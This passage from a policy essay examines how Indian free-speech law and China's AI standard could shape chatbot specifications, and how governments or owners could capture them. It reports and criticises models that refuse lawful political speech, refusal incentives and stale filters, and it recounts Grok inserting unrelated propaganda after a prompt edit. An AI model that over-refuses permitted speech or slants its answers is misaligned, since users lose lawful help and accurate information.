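As written, the Chinese standard combines two of the three ways of turning speech law into a specification. It both lists banned content and caps refusals. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously intended to produce banned content, but "all other questions shall be answered". Taken alone, that rule is more permissive than most Western companies' policies.

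A cap protects only the speech that the list leaves out, and the Chinese list leaves out very little political criticism. If India's Parliament enacted Article 4, Indian courts would find much of it hard to uphold. Harm to the nation's image is not among the eight grounds for restricting speech in Article 19(2) of the Indian Constitution. Social stability sounds like public order, which is one of those grounds, but the Chinese measures don't require a close connection between the words and any disturbance. The ban on fake information resembles the amendment to India's IT Rules that the Bombay High Court struck down in 2024.

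A model that follows the proximity test would write the canal leaflet for a calm Indian district. A Chinese developer would have good reason to treat the same leaflet as a threat to social stability, and the results on organising suggest that its model would usually refuse to write it.

Article 35 of China's constitution also promises freedom of speech. But no independent court can strike down the 2023 measures for breaching it, and the regulators who enforce the rules also decide what they mean. Indian doctrine exists to limit the state, and Shreya Singhal used it to have section 66A declared void. The high refusal rates in China are therefore poor evidence of how a model would behave under Article 19, but better evidence of what could happen if an Indian government adopted China's testing system and ignored the doctrine.

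### Lessons for an Indian standard

China has shown, across more than a thousand services, that vague legal terms can be turned into tests engineers can run. An Indian standard could do the same for public order, using the test items proposed earlier, which are based on decided cases. The risk is that once a company trains its model to pass, its test questions replace the law and determine in practice what counts as a threat to "social stability".

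So whoever writes the list has most of the power. For example, the must-not-refuse bank does not have to cover criticism of serving officials, so a model can refuse all such criticism and still meet the 5% mark. In China the regulators choose the categories, and the companies write the questions, guessing what officials want. The regulators then check the results, and Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment account of audits that focused on politically sensitive questions. The organisations that drafted the 2025 standard include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and several universities, but no court or group that represents users or journalists.

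The 5% limit on refusals is still the most useful thing for India to copy, since the IT ministry's own benchmark does not test whether a model refuses lawful political speech. India would need to change the limit in several ways, first by applying it to each subject separately. If a Chinese provider's question bank had 500 questions, 20 of them about heroic martyrs, a model could refuse all 20, answer the rest, and pass with a refusal rate of 4%. An Indian model could likewise refuse every question about Kashmir and still pass.

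Testers should also count deflections, false answers and silent omissions as failures, or developers will replace refusals with them. The 5% limit on mistaken refusals is loose. If one request in a thousand were unlawful, as assumed earlier, a model that barely met both Chinese thresholds would make more than fifty mistaken refusals for each correct one. The real ratio would probably be lower, because most requests are less sensitive than the test questions, but a national model should aim for well under 5%.

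A Chinese provider risks suspension if its model writes banned content, but at most a poor assessment result if the model refuses too much. Providers will therefore make their models refuse whenever there is doubt. An Indian standard should give both failures the same consequence, so that a model that wrongly refuses to criticise a minister is no easier to release than one that incites a riot.

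## India's own models and the routes to government control

Several Indian models could be tested against an Indian standard of this kind. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company, released Sarvam-M in May 2025 by further training a French model, then released two larger models of its own in February 2026. BharatGen, a consortium of public institutes led by IIT Bombay, released Param2 the same month. Krutrim, a private venture of Bhavish Aggarwal, who also founded the taxi company Ola, released Krutrim-2 in February 2025.

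The newest is Chariot-1, which the IT ministry launched in late November 2026. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes a language model and a speech model that covers English and ten Indian languages. The developers also built a shared alphabet for 12 Indian scripts, which cuts the number of tokens in Indian text by a factor of up to 2.5 compared with OpenAI's system. That would make it cheaper to place a long specification in Hindi or Tamil ahead of every conversation.

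No Indian developer appears to have adopted Article 19 doctrine as its specification, or to have published a document as detailed as OpenAI's Model Spec. The developers' public material mostly covers languages, size and test scores. Sarvam said it had adjusted Sarvam-M's training answers to reduce bias and suit Indian culture, but did not say what it counted as bias. If one of these models declines to criticise a minister, users cannot tell whether the cause is a law, an engineer's caution, an official's request or, in Sarvam-M's case, behaviour inherited from the French model it was built on.

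State capture would be hard to detect under these conditions. It happens when people in government control a model's specification and use it to protect themselves rather than the public. They could do this in several ways, most of which need no new law.

### Processors, data and contracts

The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years. The mission rents out processors at subsidised rates, runs a library of datasets and funds selected developers. Sarvam's award included 4,096 high-end processors for six months. Sangeeta Mahapatra, in the volume by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, observes that India combines measures to widen access to AI with central control over datasets and computing power. A ministry could make the next award depend on how a model answers questions about the government.

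The Supreme Court considered similar leverage in *Bennett Coleman v. Union of India* (1972), when newspapers depended on imported newsprint that the government rationed. The government's policy for 1972–73 also limited newspapers to ten pages. The Court accepted that the government could ration a scarce import, but struck down the page limit because it controlled the newspapers themselves. On that reasoning, the Mission may choose who gets processors but may not require recipients to stay silent about ministers in return.

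The precedent may not help much in practice. A developer that rejects the condition can rent processors elsewhere at full price, so a court might see the condition as less coercive than the page limit. A company that needs the Mission for its next model is also unlikely to sue it. If an official only hints at a condition, the company has nothing in writing to challenge.

The government can influence a model through its training data without anyone intending it. Translated text in Indian languages is scarce, and government websites supply a good deal of it. PMIndia, a collection that researchers use, consists of text from the Prime Minister's website in English and 13 Indian languages. A model that learned much of its political vocabulary from such text could describe the government's schemes in the government's terms. Developers can reduce the effect by adding newspapers and opposition speeches,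 if they can obtain the rights.

Procurement is a more ordinary way for the government to influence a model. A department that buys a chatbot for pension enquiries can reasonably restrict it to pensions. The danger is that a developer will train one model for all its customers and carry the department's preferences into the public version.

### Advisories with a penalty attached

MeitY's advisories of March 2024 on unreliable models had no clear statutory force. On 30 March 2026 it proposed amendments to change that for its advisories generally. Its *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026) presents the draft as strengthening compliance with its clarifications, advisories and directions. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* explains that platforms could previously contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence. Under the draft, a platform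 that ignored one would risk its safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what users post.

The Global Network Initiative objected in its *Statement on India's Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code* that such documents have no independent legal authority and that officials can issue them without Parliament's approval. Much the same objection succeeded in *Bijoe Emmanuel*, the national anthem case. The government could answer that the new rule would itself be law and that the advisories would only fill in its details. In August an official told Hindustan Times that the ministry might bring this part of the draft into force separately (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026).

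It is still unclear which chatbots the rule would cover. According to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), the government told Parliament in July that whether an AI service counts as an intermediary depends on its nature and what it does. A company with both a chatbot and a social network has the most to lose. If X ignored an advisory about Grok, it might risk its protection for every post on the platform. Sarvam doesn't host users' posts on that scale, so the threat would matter less to it.

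Advisories can also help users. In December 2026 the ministry asked platforms to show affected users the government's takedown notices, including the alleged violation. But Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) notes that the advisory leaves out blocking orders under section 69A of the IT Act, which are the hardest to discover.

### Blocking orders and the Sahyog portal

The government has two legal routes for getting a post taken down (Hindustan Times, *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained*, 2026). Section 69A lets the government order posts blocked on specified grounds, which resemble those in Article 19(2) but omit defamation, decency and contempt of court. Section 79 grants platforms safe harbour, which they can lose if they keep unlawful content up after the government notifies them.

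Section 69A has the better safeguards. According to Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026), a senior official must give written reasons, the authorities must hear the affected user if identifiable, and a committee must review the orders. In practice, the government keeps the orders secret, and many users never learn why a post disappeared. Sharma reports about 27,000 blocking orders between 2014 and 2020, and no case in which the review committee ordered a post restored. It seems more likely that the committee did not review the orders closely than that every order was justified.

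Section 69A of the Information Technology Act covers information "generated" in a computer, so the government could try to apply it to a chatbot's answers. An order against a post identifies the specific item to block, but a chatbot can produce new material each time it is asked. A developer who received an order about a satirical cartoon of the Prime Minister would have to guess which new cartoons were similar enough to refuse, and the safest choice would be to refuse them all. The government can also block an entire service, as it did with TikTok and 58 other apps in June 2020. The possibility of a block gives officials bargaining power even when they only telephone a company instead of issuing an order.

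In 2024 the Home Ministry launched the Sahyog portal, through which central ministries, state governments and police forces can send notices under section 79. X argued in the Karnataka High Court that officials could order removals only under section 69A or through a court. Justice M. Nagaprasanna rejected the argument in September 2025. *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*, by the digital rights group SFLC.in, explains that he treated *Shreya Singhal* as a ruling on older rules, and held that it could not control the 2021 rules. The group objects that he never properly considered whether section 79 allows takedown orders.

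The government's lawyer told the court that the notices cover, for example, "defaming the Nation" and "showing the Nation in a poor state". Article 19(2) covers neither. Defamation law protects persons and associations, and the second example closely resembles the Chinese ban on harming the nation's image. If a developer used these examples as filter categories, the model would refuse to draft a report on child malnutrition.

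X could not rely on Article 19, but most of the people whose posts it removed are citizens. Gupta (2025), in *How X's Failed Legal Challenge Reshapes Free Speech in India*, argues that the ruling lets the state avoid constitutional limits by making private companies do the censoring. The same argument applies to a user whose chatbot refuses a request because of a notice she never sees.

It is unclear how heavily officials use the portal. A freedom of information request by SFLC.in revealed only 179 requests to nine companies. But X reported receiving 29,118 government removal requests in the first six months of 2025 and complying with 26,641 (91%), according to BOOM's *X Corp Appeals Karnataka HC Again, Cites 91% Compliance Rate*. The two figures presumably cover different periods and routes.

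X appealed, and on 10 March 2026 two judges asked the government to respond, according to South First's *Karnataka HC seeks Union government's response on X Corp's petition*. They later listed a challenge by news publishers alongside X's appeal, The Quint's *Karnataka High Court declines to issue notice on DIGIPUB plea* reported. Unlike X, the publishers can invoke the rights of Indian citizens.

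### Three hours to comply

The three-hour removal deadline of February 2026 replaced a 36-hour one. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* describes the deadline as part of a package that also requires labels on synthetic media. The labelling duty does not clearly apply to a chatbot's written answers, because the definition in Fox Mandal's *AI content MeitY notifies much anticipated IT amendment rules* covers only "audio, visual or audio-visual information".

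If the deadline applied to a model, the developer's engineers would have no time to retrain it, and its lawyers would have little time to read the notice. The developer could only add a filter. Suppose police in one town object to a slogan during a strike, and the developer blocks it to meet the deadline. Three years later, the filter still stops a historian from quoting the slogan, because nobody was responsible for removing it. A simple remedy would be to give every emergency filter an expiry date.

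### Choosing the drafters

A government that appoints the people who write a specification hardly needs orders or deadlines, because those drafters can produce a far stricter model while citing only valid law. For instance, a compliant drafter could choose the "tendency" test in *Kedar Nath Singh* over the proximity test. Whoever updates the specification has the same opportunity after every new judgment.

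India recently had a dispute about appointments of this kind. In March 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the Prime Minister, the leader of the opposition and the Chief Justice should together recommend election commissioners until Parliament passed a law on the subject. The law Parliament passed that December replaced the Chief Justice with a minister chosen by the Prime Minister, which gives the government two of the three votes. The government could gain a majority on a national model's drafting committee in the same way, and fewer people would notice.

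### What a model learns from enforcement

Indian courts often rule for the speaker, but usually long after the police have acted. In 2021 police in Madhya Pradesh arrested the comedian Munawar Faruqui for remarks that allegedly offended religious feelings. Sharma notes that no recording confirmed he had made them in his performance. The lower court repeatedly denied him bail, and the High Court refused it too. He spent more than a month in custody before the Supreme Court released him. In 2022 police arrested Mohammed Zubair, who co-founded a fact-checking website, over a four-year-old tweet.

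In 2025 police arrested Professor Ali Khan Mahmudabad for social media posts about Operation Sindoor, India's military action against Pakistan that May. The charges included endangering the country's sovereignty under section 152 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita. After investigators filed a closure report in one of his two cases, the Supreme Court quashed that case and stopped the trial court from proceeding with the other.

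If engineers collected arrests, charges and blocked posts and labelled them all "unlawful", their model would learn that Faruqui's alleged jokes and Mahmudabad's posts were crimes. The blocking orders from 2014 to 2020 would add thousands more examples and no corrections. A model trained on judgments would learn a more permissive rule, closer to what the Constitution allows.

The judgments also leave gaps. The Supreme Court granted Faruqui bail without deciding whether the alleged jokes were an offence. Many people accept the removal of their content because they can't afford a lawyer, and a case that a nervous prosecutor drops sets no precedent. The developer would therefore have to treat a missing judgment as a missing label, not as proof that the police were right.

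Enforcement can also be too lenient, especially towards powerful speakers. India Hate Lab, a research group in Washington, recorded 266 speeches against minorities by senior BJP leaders during the 2024 election campaign. Official accounts streamed the speeches online, and by February 2025 Facebook had removed three of the videos. The group used its own definition of hate speech, and some of the speeches may be lawful under the proximity test, but it would be surprising if nearly all were.

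Since February 2026, X has told scores of users that it had blocked their posts in India. Many of the posts were satire or came from opposition politicians, according to Human Rights Watch. This evidence covers posts the government asked X to block, so it is not directly comparable with the evidence of what Facebook failed to remove, and nobody outside government has a full list of orders. Even so, a model that learned from both would probably treat jokes about the Prime Minister with caution and speeches by his party leniently.

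Enforcement is also uneven under parties other than the BJP. The Telangana police brought their three cases against Nalla Balu over posts about a Congress government. Judges can be inconsistent too, as Sharma shows by comparing the responses to two attacks on the judiciary. The Supreme Court began contempt proceedings against a YouTuber over allegations about one of its judges, but took no action against a Member of Parliament who blamed the Chief Justice for civil unrest.

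### Courts as a check, and the risk of private capture

Courts have sometimes stopped the executive before it could do much harm. Kunal Kamra, another comedian, was the lead petitioner against the 2023 rule on government fact-checking, which the Bombay High Court struck down in *Kunal Kamra v. Union of India* (2024). The Supreme Court had already suspended the ministry's fact-checking unit on 21 March 2024, a day after the ministry set it up. Courts have also suspended parts of the 2021 rules that would have put digital news publishers under government oversight.

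In March 2025, after Kamra had the rule annulled, police opened a case against him for a comedy routine in which he called Maharashtra's deputy chief minister a traitor. Sharma reports that the Bombay High Court protected him from arrest but refused to quash the case, so he could still face prosecution.

In September 2026 a man from Ahmedabad asked the Supreme Court to make the government and platforms find and block "anti-national" content. The judges refused to hear the petition and told him to use other remedies, according to The New Indian Express' *SC rejects plea for identifying, removing, blocking anti-national content on social media* (2026). The government had not brought the petition, so the refusal was not a defeat for it. But the judges did decline a request to expand censorship, and a specification writer can at least conclude that "anti-national" has not become a legal category.

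A private owner can also misuse a specification, so keeping the government out would not remove the risk of capture. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts. One person had apparently altered what millions of users read. An Indian owner who needs government licences, contracts or subsidies could change a model to suit ministers without being asked.

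One advantage of private models is that users can leave, whereas a ministry's chatbot for welfare claims may have no competitor. The case for legal limits is therefore strongest where the state runs the model or requires people to use it.

### Unjust laws

Most of these routes involve orders of doubtful legality, which a model faithful to Article 19 could disregard, but a valid but unjust law is a harder case. During the Emergency of 1975–77 the government censored the press and jailed its opponents. In *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla* (1976) a majority of the Supreme Court held that detainees could not ask a court to release them while the right to do so was suspended. The Court did not overrule the decision until 2017.

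A model in 1976 would have had to tell a prisoner's family that the courts could not help them, because it was true. Saying so would not have meant approving of the law. A request for a leaflet calling the detentions wrong would have been harder to handle if a censor had banned such leaflets. Here too the doctrine allowed more speech than the government admitted, since the Bombay High Court set aside some of the censor's bans that year, but a user could not have counted on that in advance.

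Under one proposal, a human rights backstop, the model follows national law unless that law violates an internationally recognised right. A developer could then reject a law against criticising the government but obey one against fraud. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a weak basis for this rule because it lets states suspend its guarantee of free expression during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The backstop could therefore be weakest during emergencies, when people most need it. Even outside emergencies, the Covenant can support opposite answers, as it did when the Oversight Board split over the sword meme.

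A model that decides for itself which laws are unjust could also reject good ones, such as the 1989 Act on atrocities against Dalits, for restricting speech too much. It is safer for people to decide the exceptions beforehand and write them down. A short list could forbid a model from presenting government propaganda as its own neutral answer, hiding that it shortened a reply because of a law, or helping to identify an anonymous critic so that the critic can be punished for peaceful speech.

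If a statute required one of these things, the developer would have to decide whether to challenge it, comply or withdraw the model. Any decision to disobey would then stay with people who can explain it to a court. BharatGen could hardly defy the government that pays for it, so the list would protect users of a public model only if Parliament or a court had endorsed the list. Openly released weights help a little, because anyone with a copy can keep running the older version.

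### Safeguards against capture

A published specification would let a journalist compare what a model refuses with what its developer has promised. It would have exposed the difference between a rule about incitement and a rule about "showing the Nation in a poor state". But a filter can contradict the specification, so the developer should publish its filters' rules as well. The rules under section 69A require confidentiality, so the developer may be unable to disclose a particular order. It could still try to publish the number of orders it receives each quarter.

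Using only final judgments as sources would keep arrests, advisories and police notices out of the training data. It would also exclude the Karnataka ruling on Sahyog until the appeals are over. The rule needs an exception for new statutes, because the first judgment on a statute may take years, and a drafter should read new statutes narrowly until then. The rule offers no protection if the courts themselves change their position. The government's lawyer told the Karnataka court that the government was considering seeking a review of *Shreya Singhal*.

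Appointing independent drafters helps address the problem of choosing between two valid precedents, which publication and good sources cannot. Their independence depends on who appoints and pays them. One design would give one seat each to the government, the opposition, the bar and a journalists' body. Members would serve a single term, and nobody could remove them over a drafting decision. Such a committee might be slow and would often disagree. It should publish its dissents, so that users who read one in favour of the proximity test would at least know that the majority had a choice.

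The public log of changes proposed earlier for rules on religion should cover the whole specification. For each change, it should show the old wording, the new wording and the legal basis. Grok's altered prompt suggests how much damage an unrecorded edit can do. A new base model can also behave differently under the same wording, and a log of the text would not show this. The developer should therefore rerun a fixed set of lawful and unlawful requests after every update and publish any verdict that has changed.

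A right to challenge refusals is the only one of these safeguards that the person affected can initiate. Mahapatra recommends rights of contestation for users and independent oversight of high-risk systems. India already has committees that hear users' appeals against social media companies, but the central government appoints their members, so they would be poor judges of a model's refusal to criticise a minister.

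The number of appeals would also be a problem. At the error rate of the best German results, a model that receives ten million requests a day would wrongly refuse about 170,000 of them. If one in a hundred of those users complained, reviewers would have 1,700 new cases every day. They would have to group similar refusals, give a reasoned decision on one from each group, and make the developer correct the rest. If a ministry ordered the refusal, the user should also be able to go to court.

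Sarvam or Krutrim could publish a specification and a log without anyone's permission. Independent appointments and enforceable appeals would probably need a statute, and the government's position on an AI law has shifted. In December 2025 it told Parliament that India did not yet need a single AI law. By 23 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was saying that AI's risks warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

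On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, focused on safety and deepfakes, as IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported. It was still not out on 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The delay gives people who want a right to challenge political refusals time to ask for it before the ministry settles its consultation questions.
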